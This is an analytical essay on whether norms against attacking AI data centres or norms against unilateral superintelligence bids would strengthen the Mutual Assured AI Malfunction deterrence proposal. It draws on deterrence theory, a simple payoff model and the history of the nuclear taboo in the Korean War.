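# Norms against attacking AI facilities and norms against superintelligence bids: the conflict over sabotage threats

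## Two possible norms and why they conflict

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it, but several companies are trying, and strategists have begun to ask what governments would do if a rival came close. One answer is that states could deter one another from racing towards it by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to build it. The credibility of such a threat would depend partly on what conduct states consider acceptable. A norm against attacking AI facilities would make the threat less credible, while a norm against unilateral attempts to build superintelligence would make it more credible.

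### One attack, two descriptions

Suppose that the intelligence services of state A learn that a laboratory in state B is about to hand its AI research over to AI systems, which will write the code, run the experiments and design their own successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". In the paper's illustration, a laboratory runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A's leaders fear that B may lose control of what it builds, which would endanger everyone, or that B may keep control and be able to dictate terms to every other state.

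A's hackers can reach the cooling system of B's data centre. If they shut it down, the chips overheat, the work stops for some months, and probably nobody dies.

If most governments hold to a norm against strikes that covers cyber sabotage as well as physical attack, A has committed an outrage. It attacked an industrial site in peacetime, in a country that had attacked no one, because of a guess about what the machines there might one day make possible. B can retaliate and call it self-defence. If most governments instead hold to a norm against superintelligence bids, B was already the offender, and A's attack on the cooling system was enforcement, perhaps even a service to third countries. Which government has to justify itself for the same attack therefore depends on which norm other governments expect states to follow.

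*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that accompanied the paper, replaces the letters with countries. It describes a scenario in which Beijing is close to superintelligence and Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and it predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in much the same way to an American lead. A government that wants the world to accept its sabotage as enforcement of a norm against superintelligence bids will therefore find its rivals calling their own sabotage enforcement too.

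A "superintelligence bid" is an effort by a state or company to build superintelligence first, in a way that rivals could read as an attempt at dominance. B's project can be a bid in this sense even if B's leaders sincerely think of it as commerce or medical research, because the danger of conflict comes from how A reads it.

### What a norm is and how it restrains

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and reports that scholars generally accept this definition. A group has to share the standard. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) gives the example of commercial cyber espionage. American complaints did not create a norm against it, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. A strategist's recommendation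 is therefore not enough to create a norm against strikes or against superintelligence bids. Norms also vary in strength, so a weak expectation against hitting data centres may already exist, and the attacks of 2026 offer a first chance to look for it.

Observers usually notice a norm when somebody breaks it, because the breach draws disapproval. Stigma, the disgrace attached to such an act, harms whoever commits it even when the act brings an advantage. Excuses are also evidence of a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which kept explaining why it had to go on using land mines in Korea. Without an emerging norm against land mines, it would have had nothing to explain. In the opening case, if A bombs a data centre and then justifies it at length, its diplomats have recognised some norm against strikes. If B insists that its project is nowhere near superintelligence, that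 suggests a norm against bids, or at least that B's leaders fear one.

Norms overlap with laws but are not the same. Many strong norms have no legal standing, and some laws, such as those against file sharing, have little normative support. The gap can be wide in international law. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which signed the convention against discrimination against women. A treaty protecting data centres could therefore enter into force without restraining anyone, even though an unwritten norm can restrain states considerably. Norms do need to specify who must do what, as laws can. "AI should serve humanity" is at most a principle, because it assigns no duty to anyone.

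A norm is harder to separate from a calculation of interest. If A leaves B's data centre alone because B would hit back, fear of retaliation is enough to explain the restraint. If A would hold off even against a B that could not hit back, because the act would disgrace it, a norm is probably at work. But disgrace also harms A, and a cold-blooded leader can weigh that harm along with every other consequence. Finnemore and Sikkink accept this and argue against treating norms and rational choice as opposites. States often follow norms they dislike, much as people put on neckties. The useful distinction is the source of the harm, which for a norm is solely other people's shared belief about proper conduct.

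Several mechanisms turn that belief into restraint. One is shame, since leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves, although Finnemore and Sikkink concede that research on individuals is hard to generalise to states. Condemnation abroad can also weaken a leader's position at home, because citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it. Allies matter because a state conforms most readily to the expectations of a group it identifies with. Finnemore observes that Western governments feel more pressure from a United Nations expert group on cyber norms than from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. A state that gets a reputation as a rogue also loses trust it needs in its other dealings.

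Precedent gives A's leaders another reason to hold back. Norms can grow out of repeated behaviour that nobody challenges. The United States indicted five Chinese hackers in 2014 partly to stop state espionage for commercial gain from coming to seem normal. If A's attack on B draws little protest, the next such attack will look more ordinary, and it could be aimed at A's own data centres. Scholars of nuclear weapons call this general kind of restraint self-deterrence, because it comes from a state's own concerns about morality, reputation or precedent and not from fear of retaliation.

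Either AI norm would have to compete with existing norms. A norm against superintelligence bids would compete with the habit of treating research as a country's own affair and with the general prohibition on using force against other states. A norm against attacking AI facilities would compete with the conviction that a government may do what it must when survival is at stake. Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm rarely takes off before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join. It is hard to imagine either AI norm doing the same, given how few states can build frontier AI and how much of it is in the United States and China.

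### Deterrence and the promise to spare

Deterrence means persuading somebody not to act by threatening a consequence they want to avoid. It works only if the target believes the other side is both able and willing to carry out the threat. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer from the think tank Defense Priorities, calls such a threat credible. The target also has to know about the threat, which is a problem when the threat is a cyberattack. A can show B a missile and still be able to use it, but if A reveals a security hole in B's cooling system, B can close it.

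To deter, a threat must come with an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies. McCallion takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "One more step and I'll shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "and if you stop I won't". A target that expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop, and may have a reason to grab for the gun.

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that a lack of assurances explains much of the poor record of threats. By the counts he cites, American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on the method. In his best example, Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein came to believe that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions on his country. He told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he refused to comply. Pauly describes an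 assurance dilemma in which the steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less so. These cases are mostly attempts to make a state give something up, which strategists call compellence and usually consider harder than deterrence, so the percentages do not transfer directly to A's threat. However, a threat A makes to deter B from starting recursion would become compellence if A made it even a week after the systems had started work, because B would then have to shut something down to comply.

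Two of the obstacles that Pauly describes would trouble B in particular. First, a target may face several coercers, so giving way to one does not protect it from the rest. Second, complying may reveal information that invites new threats. For example, if B opens its data centre to inspectors to prove its innocence, it also shows them where the cooling plant is.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation afterwards. A threat to wreck B's training run is mainly denial, whereas a threat to respond to the run with sanctions or attacks on B's ports would be punishment. Many theorists consider denial more convincing because a rival can see the means of denial in place but has to guess whether a threat of punishment will be carried out. In the textbook case, denial is defensive, as when troops stationed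 on an ally's soil make an invasion look hopeless without attacking anyone. A has no comparable defence and can deny B success only by sabotaging something in B's territory. Denial is usually more compatible with norms against aggression than punishment is, but here it requires A to strike first.

A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that may arise later, while a pre-emptive strike answers an attack believed to be imminent. Writers on AI use the words loosely. The abstract of *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to "preventive sabotage", while the TIME essay calls the same thing "preemptive". A's strike would be preventive, because B is not about to attack anyone. A's lawyers would reply that a rival with superintelligence could win before anyone saw an attack coming, so waiting until an attack was imminent would be too late. Similar reasoning has been applied to nuclear weapons. Hendrycks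 and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

### Why AI projects are open to sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival powers deter one another's superintelligence bids by threatening sabotage. A state that makes a bid should expect its rivals to disable the project, with covert tampering if that is enough and with open cyberattacks or even missiles if not. This expectation keeps states from trying, much as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking one another.

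The idea depends on present-day AI facilities being easy to find and attack. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, housed together in very large buildings that need power and cooling on an industrial scale. These buildings are visible to satellites and cannot be moved, and an attacker could strike a nearby power plant instead of the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues add that no current defence would protect a site above ground from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult and later expansion nearly impossible. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction.

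In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that this kind of standoff is stable only while rivals can see and sabotage one another's projects. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs so many chips, but warn that this could change. They add that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep their work from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage it.

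### How the norms would pull on the threat

A norm against strikes would make A's threat less credible. If an attack would bring disgrace and quarrels with allies, B's leaders may conclude that A is bluffing and go ahead with their bid. A norm against bids would make the threat more credible, because A could expect approval, or at least silence, and B could expect less sympathy. The norms conflict mainly because they have opposite effects on the threat, but B must also believe A's promise to spare it if it complies. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to power and a reputation for restraint. A long record of leaving data centres alone would make A's promise more believable but its threat less so. A norm against bids would make the promise more believable only if it clearly defined what counts as a bid. Otherwise, B cannot tell what it has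 to stop doing, and A may mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for the beginning of a bid.

One objection is that neither norm matters, because a government that believes its survival is at stake will ignore both. Hendrycks and colleagues argue almost entirely from states' interests, and they say the standoff needs no lengthy treaty negotiations as long as states recognise their situation. If the objection is right, a norm against strikes could not remove the threat of sabotage, and a norm against superintelligence bids would add little to it. If it is wrong, people who promote either norm change that threat, even if they don't intend to.

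The conflict raises three questions. The first is which norm governments should cultivate if they can cultivate only one. The second is whether both can hold at once, perhaps through a rule that permits some kinds of interference and forbids others, or whether every exception to one would weaken the other. The third is what nuclear self-deterrence implies for AI. Nuclear-armed states have refrained from using nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none to retaliate with, and the stigma that scholars call the nuclear taboo may be part of the reason. A similar stigma might hold back a government that had threatened to disable a rival's data centre, and rivals who foresaw this would discount the threat. But in the opening case, it is not obvious which act is more like using a nuclear weapon, A's attack on the data centre or B's decision to let the AI systems there take over the research.

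## How a threat of sabotage could deter a superintelligence bid

Stigma might keep A from attacking B's data centre, but that matters only if A's threat would otherwise have stopped B. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it would. In their paper, they predict that states will sabotage one another's superintelligence bids, and they recommend that governments make the resulting standoff more orderly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the prediction with the recommendation, and they set out to dispute only the prediction.

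### Why a rival would sabotage a bid

MAIM starts from two fears that A's leaders have in the opening case, that B will lose control of a superintelligence or that B will keep control and dominate everyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the danger of domination comes more from speed than from any particular weapon. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than others could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. B could promise to use its power peacefully, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from Washington would reassure Russia, for instance. A therefore has reason to fear the bid even if it doesn't know whether B's leaders are aggressive or its engineers are careless.

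Critics mostly dispute how dangerous B would be if it kept control of its AI. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) put China only about six months behind the United States. A lead that short might never let the leader dominate, particularly if the follower could steal the leader's models. James Fearon, in a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a large lead would free a country from nuclear deterrence (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to rely on a plan it could not test under real conditions, while the defender could add decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people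 across a broad range of tasks, would give its owner limited leverage over a country like the United States or China.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a short lead could matter because of an "intelligence recursion". If AI systems do AI research at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability before the follower catches up. A may act on this forecast even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. Some beliefs could make leaders less worried about a rival's lead. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on B's project rather than sabotage it.

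A frightened rival would also need the means to act. The original paper emphasises large, exposed data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to lax security at most laboratories and to chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. B could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort that it would rather spend on getting ahead.

A would use these means in order of severity, along an escalation ladder from covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives B a chance to back down and lets A find out whether they are enough. Each step also shows B that A is serious. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China might need to show this, because many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

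Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, and they recommend measures to make it less dangerous. Governments would discuss in advance which activities would provoke a response and how severe it would be. The clearest candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and give the victim less reason to escalate. States would avoid sheltering their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as a drastic escalation. Inspections would help rivals tell whether a data centre was being used for a superintelligence bid or only to run consumer services.

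The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which either Cold War superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas A would sabotage B before B had attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War peace, which held because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it refutes them. They argue that B will be reluctant to start a project it expects to lose, even if it would never learn who had sabotaged it.

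### An illustrative model

A small model can separate the beliefs on which the threat depends. The numbers are invented for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter. B's leaders compare the value of a bid with the value of holding back. Superintelligence is worth V to them if they build it first, the bid costs C whether or not it succeeds, and holding back is worth W. A detects the bid with probability d. If A detects it, A is willing to act with probability q. If A acts, sabotage ends the bid with probability s. The chance that A stops B is therefore d·q·s, and a bid pays if

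(1 − d·q·s)·V − C > W

Suppose that V is 100, C is 20, W is 30, and both d and s are 0.8. If B's leaders think A is very likely to act, with q at 0.9, a bid is worth 22.4 to them, which is less than W, so they hold back. If they put q at 0.5, a bid is worth 48 and they go ahead. They hold back when q is above about 0.78.

| Change to the starting values | Value of a bid | Value of holding back | Does B bid? |
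|---|---|---|---|
| A is very willing to act (q = 0.9) | 22.4 | 30 | No |
| A is hesitant (q = 0.5) | 48 | 30 | Yes |
| A is a little less hesitant (q = 0.6) | 41.6 | 30 | Yes |
| A is as hesitant as that, but the prize is smaller (q = 0.6, V = 80) | 29.3 | 30 | No |
| A is certain to act, but sabotage usually fails (q = 1, s = 0.4) | 48 | 30 | Yes |
| A is certain to act, but the prize is larger (q = 1, V = 200) | 52 | 30 | Yes |
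| A is certain to act, but holding back is worth nothing (q = 1, W = 0) | 16 | 0 | Yes |

A norm against strikes lowers q, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 would make the bid worthwhile. A norm against bids raises q and also lowers V, because other governments might refuse to trade or cooperate with a state that had defied them to seize the lead. If this reduced the prize from 100 to 80, the q needed to deter the bid would fall from 0.78 to 0.59. However, V would probably fall least for the most dangerous bidder, because a leader who expects to dominate every other state has little reason to worry about what they think of him.

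The norm against strikes might also raise W by making A's promise to spare B if it complies more believable. With q at 0.7, B would hold back if W rose from 30 to 40. The norm's net effect would depend on whether it weakened the threat more than it strengthened the promise.

With these values for the prize, the cost and restraint, A can deter B only if A's chance of stopping the bid is at least 0.5. That chance is the product of the three probabilities, so if d times s is below 0.5, B will bid even if A is certain to act. In that case, a change in norms that affects only A's willingness to act could not prevent the bid.

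### What B gains by holding back

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would deter B. They argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting AI development would be essentially as bad for B as being hit. B loses its programme if it halts or is hit, but may keep it if it defies the threat. In the model, this amounts to setting W at zero. A bid is then worth 16 to B even if A is certain to act, which is more than W.

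Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. A could reserve its most severe threats for the riskiest methods, especially recursion, to push B towards safer ones. B would also have to divert resources from research to protection. If B did so while refusing inspections, A would learn something about B's intentions.

The point about methods is the most persuasive part of this reply, because it changes how much B loses by obeying. If the red line forbids only recursion, B can obey and still sell AI services, continue human-led research and use AI throughout its economy, so W is well above zero. The RAND objection applies fully only if the red line is so broad that B would have to give up its AI programme.

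The value of restraint to B also depends on what A does with its own AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how advocates of racing rank the outcomes for a state. It does best if it races alone, next best if nobody races, worse if both race, and worst if it holds back while its rival races. They reject the conclusion that states should race. But if B's leaders see their position this way, holding back is attractive only while A holds back too. If A threatened B's project while running its own bid, it would give B more reason to risk sabotage.

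*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws seven conditions for successful deterrence from the academic literature. The unwanted action must be impossible without crossing a red line, which the threatening state must be able to monitor and communicate clearly. That state must be able and willing to carry out its threat, and its rival must believe this. The threatened loss must outweigh the gain from the unwanted action, and the rival's leaders must be responsive to such losses and gains. MIRI raises the size of the gain from superintelligence as a further problem.

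The condition about loss and gain is hard for MAIM to meet because its own premises make the gain large. Leaders who believe that superintelligence brings permanent security, and that losing the race brings subjugation, may value it at far more than 100. If V rises above about 139 and nothing else changes, B will bid no matter how willing A is to act.

MIRI infers that A would probably have to threaten more than the project itself. Suppose that holding back is worth nothing to B and that A is certain to act on any bid it detects. A bid is worth 16 to B, but if A also inflicts a punishment that reduces B's payoff by 25 whenever it detects the bid, that value falls to −4 and B holds back. A would then be relying on deterrence by punishment rather than by denial, and MIRI considers punishment more likely to escalate out of control. Punishment would also be harder to justify. A might persuade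 other governments that disabling a dangerous project was self-defence, but it would struggle to persuade them that attacking B's ports was.

MIRI acknowledges that caution could favour deterrence. The model assumes that B's leaders care only about the average outcome, but real leaders often dislike risk. A high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop them even if the average outcome favoured a bid. Fear could instead push leaders to bid if they thought their rival was about to win.

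### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Damage to hardware may also be incomplete. MIRI says Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI also describes games simulating a race between the United States and China, in which the two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret and both continued more slowly. The writer had yet to see sabotage halt AI development in one of these games, even when players used physical attacks, but notes that the sample is small.

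Mazarr recalls a stronger claim from the RAND commentary, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. Both can be right, because a country's AI industry may include hundreds of sites while its most advanced project depends on a few of them. A would have an easier task if it only had to stop that project, but a harder one if B could spread the work across many sites. Copies of an AI system that do research might be easier to disperse than the training of a single model.

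Delay might sometimes be enough. Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it sets the project back by at least six months. If A is six months behind B, a delay of that length would erase B's lead, but A has least reason to attack when B's lead is so short. Delay is more useful to A just before a recursion, because A could use the time to negotiate or to move up the ladder. But delay would not deter every bidder. If successful sabotage deprives B of only half the prize, a bid in the model is worth 48 even when A is certain to act.

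Sabotage could also deprive B of the benefit of a model it managed to finish. Delaney suggests that B might not trust the model with military tasks if A had tampered with its training, or merely claimed to have. This would matter most to a government that wanted superintelligence for military use.

B can try to make its project harder to disrupt, and some of MAIM's critics want states to do this. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry. If governments took this advice, s would fall. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive and heavily protected race would make panic more likely, but they also count the burden of protection as a benefit of MAIM, because it slows the bidder. Whether it slows the bidder for long enough depends on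 how quickly the protection becomes effective.

### Whether A would recognise a bid in time

MIRI considers the red line MAIM's most serious weakness. AI research becomes automated gradually, so B could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model that B builds for ordinary programming may also be good at AI research. B could therefore move from permitted work to a recursion very quickly, and A might have little time to respond.

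Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the problem from an intelligence agency's point of view. Agencies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much, and satellites cannot detect them. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having used much less infrastructure than American companies needed for comparable work. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than agencies can confirm it, and that many laboratories at different sites may contribute to it. The access that lets A monitor B's project also lets A steal from it, so B may see this spying as part of A's own bid.

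Poor information can make a state miss a real bid or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Both governments know that such mistakes are possible, so each may feel pressure to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

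Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but poor visibility still weakens the threat, because B has less to fear from a rival that may never notice its bid. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a bid is worth 48 to B even when A is certain to act on any bid it detects.

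Hendrycks and Khoja have better answers on timing and on red lines. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave A time to act. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. But ambiguity can deter a state that does not want to find out where the line is. It works less well against a state that has already decided to approach the line in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the lower rungs of the ladder against such a state. If talks failed to make the limit clear, A would use mild sabotage to show B that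 it had gone too far.

Inspections would help A recognise a bid, but MIRI finds MAIM's way of obtaining them circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make B accept inspectors, but the threat is believable only if A can already see when B crosses the line, and A needs the inspectors for that. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with espionage and sabotage that states can carry out on their own, and to develop later into agreed verification. This avoids the circularity only if espionage is good enough from the start to show A when B crosses the line.

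MIRI would move the red line back to something easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. A would then be more likely to detect a violation (d rises), but B would have to give up more of AI's ordinary benefits to comply (W falls). The change therefore brings back some of the RAND objection that B loses too much by complying.

### Retaliation, norms and the will to attack

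Even if A is well informed and able to sabotage B's bid, it might not do so. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem with the credibility of the threat, because B can deter the sabotage in turn. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who believed this might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could strengthen this deterrent by committing in advance to massive retaliation. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's post, calls this "effective hardening" and concedes that it is a plausible but destabilising option.

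Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation. This is true of A's threat, which is to disable the project before B can benefit from it. But B's threat to retaliate might still stop A from acting.

Fear of retaliation should deter states less on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state can hardly punish an attack if it cannot tell who was responsible, and that threats to punish limited attacks are hard to make credible. Some forms of sabotage are also cheap enough that an attacker may try them even if they will probably fail. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services and cyber commands need little justification to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it, since that is already their job.

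Current norms probably do little to prevent covert sabotage and much more to discourage open physical attack. Delaney considers cyberattacks already normalised but thinks a physical attack on a rival's civilian AI project would be far outside what states now accept. Wildeford and Delaney likewise think most people see training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger.

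Delaney's estimates suggest how much a change in A's willingness could achieve. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI development effectively enough to delay it by six months. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates make MAIM about 25 per cent likely to describe events correctly. If effective Chinese sabotage were certain, the figure would rise only to 42 per cent.

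Norms could account for only part of that increase. Delaney also doubts Chinese sabotage because of unclear red lines, fear of escalation and the possibility that China would rather follow closely behind. But a norm against bids might also make the United States more willing to back down, because fewer others would sympathise with it if it retaliated. These estimates come from one researcher, and they are evidence against the idea that a change in norms alone could make MAIM reliable.

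Suppose that A would readily attempt covert sabotage (q = 0.9), but that it usually fails to end a project (s = 0.4). Suppose also that physical attack is much more effective (s = 0.9), but that A is reluctant to use it (q = 0.4). If d remains 0.8, either threat on its own leaves a bid worth 51.2, so B goes ahead. The covert threat fails because sabotage is too weak, and a more permissive norm would not help much, since A is already willing to attempt it. The physical threat fails because A is too reluctant to carry it out. If A's willingness to attack physically doubled to 0.8, a bid would be worth 22.4 and B would hold back.

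A norm against bids could bring about that change only if the norm against strikes had been holding A back. If A was afraid of B's missiles, approval from other governments would make little difference. The threat therefore seems weak mostly because of limits on detection and capability and fear of retaliation. Norms matter mainly at the top of the ladder, where they are hardest to distinguish from fear. Telling the two apart requires cases in which a state could have used a stigmatised weapon against an opponent that could not answer in kind.

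## How the nuclear taboo restrained the states that held the weapons

Nuclear-armed states have fought several wars against opponents without nuclear weapons and lost some of them. The United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, but neither used nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation from the enemy cannot explain this restraint. If stigma explains it, a similar stigma might keep A from sabotaging B's project even when B could not retaliate.

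In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) separates these wars from the standoff between the superpowers. He thinks the prospect of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons on each other. In all the other cases he discusses, from Korea to Afghanistan, the potential target was a country without nuclear weapons, and he gives a taboo much of the credit for the restraint.

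### Reasons to leave a weapon unused

A leader who could use a nuclear weapon without risking a nuclear reply may still refuse because of moral stigma, reputation or fear of precedent, which is called self-deterrence. Holding back because the enemy's ally might enter the war is ordinary deterrence, even if the ally would send only infantry.

Scholars weigh the motives differently. *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, an article published by the US Army War College, recounts that Scott Sagan traced self-deterrence to pressure from important allies or public opinion, while T. V. Paul defined it in terms of reputational concerns that a state imposes on itself. Paul's 2009 book calls the result a tradition of non-use. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) uses the stronger word "taboo" for the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, which she distinguishes from the fact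 that nobody has used them since 1945. The word suggests an act so forbidden that people hardly think about it, and she admits that the norm was weaker than that in its early years. The distinction matters in a crisis because a government might break a tradition once the benefits outweighed the damage to its reputation, but under a full taboo it would not weigh them.

Realists, who explain what states do by their power and material interests, doubt that the taboo had any effect of its own. They can explain why states didn't use nuclear weapons by shortages of bombs, a lack of good targets or the risk of a wider war. Other scholars accept the taboo but see it as a sensible convention. According to a later article by Tannenwald, they reason that a rule against using nuclear weapons is obviously rational because the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them.

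To compare the explanations, Tannenwald studied American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, in which leaders could have used nuclear weapons without fear of a nuclear reply. If material interests were enough to explain the decisions, officials should have discussed only matters such as stockpiles, targets and escalation. If a taboo mattered, they should also have mentioned it, either because they feared other people's disapproval or because they believed in it themselves. The comparison is slightly biased towards the taboo, because Tannenwald allows her own explanation to include material interests but requires the realist one to exclude norms, so hers is bound to fit more of the evidence. The most persuasive evidence therefore comes from officials who resented the taboo, since they had no reason to invent it.

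The nuclear taboo did not exist in 1945. Most American generals and politicians saw the atomic bomb as an extension of the bombing that had already flattened cities in Europe and Japan, and 80 per cent of Americans surveyed after the war supported its use. The taboo developed later, so a technology's destructive power does not automatically produce a stigma against using it.

### Korea

By 1950, American leaders were more hesitant to use atomic weapons. Their troops in Korea had retreated to a small area around the port of Pusan that summer, and in November Chinese armies entered the war. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949 but could do little to threaten the United States. When President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering atomic weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to argue against them. Earlier in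 November, a State Department official had warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". He thought using it would damage the country's standing even if the military result was the same as conventional weapons could have achieved.

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had more practical objections. They wanted to keep a small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Truman's own abhorrence of nuclear weapons also restrained him. When the air force reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a large dam on the Yalu River, he refused to use one.

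Tannenwald suggests that stigma contributed to some of the practical obstacles too. American forces were unprepared for nuclear war on the battlefield partly because Truman had been reluctant to prepare them. Officers also tended to find good targets only if they wanted to use the bomb. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, since one could attribute almost any practical obstacle to the taboo.

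By 1953 the United States had 1,187 bombs, up from 250 in 1949, and President Eisenhower thought that using some of them could end the Korean War more cheaply. In National Security Council meetings, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about a "tabu" on atomic weapons and discussed how to destroy it. Dulles conceded that world opinion made it impossible to use an atomic bomb at the time. Both men were speaking privately and had no motive to exaggerate a constraint they disliked, so their complaints are good evidence that it restrained them.

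Even so, the taboo might not have held. In May 1953 the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, in case the peace talks broke down. A few weeks later China agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo kept the United States from casually using nuclear weapons and gained time, but that the outcome also depended on Chinese restraint.

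Fear of setting a precedent seems to have played almost no part in this restraint. Schelling does not recall anyone in Washington worrying much about losing the chance to build a tradition of non-use, and Tannenwald finds little sign of such concerns before the early 1960s. Some officials wanted to set a precedent for using nuclear weapons. General K. D. Nichols, a leading promoter of the weapons in the Pentagon, favoured using them against China to show that the United States was willing to use anything in its arsenal. In 1954, Dulles and Admiral Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed atomic strikes to save the French, whom Vietnamese forces were besieging at Dien Bien Phu. Schelling, following the historian and former official McGeorge Bundy, thinks part of their aim was to make atomic bombs acceptable to the world.

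### Vietnam

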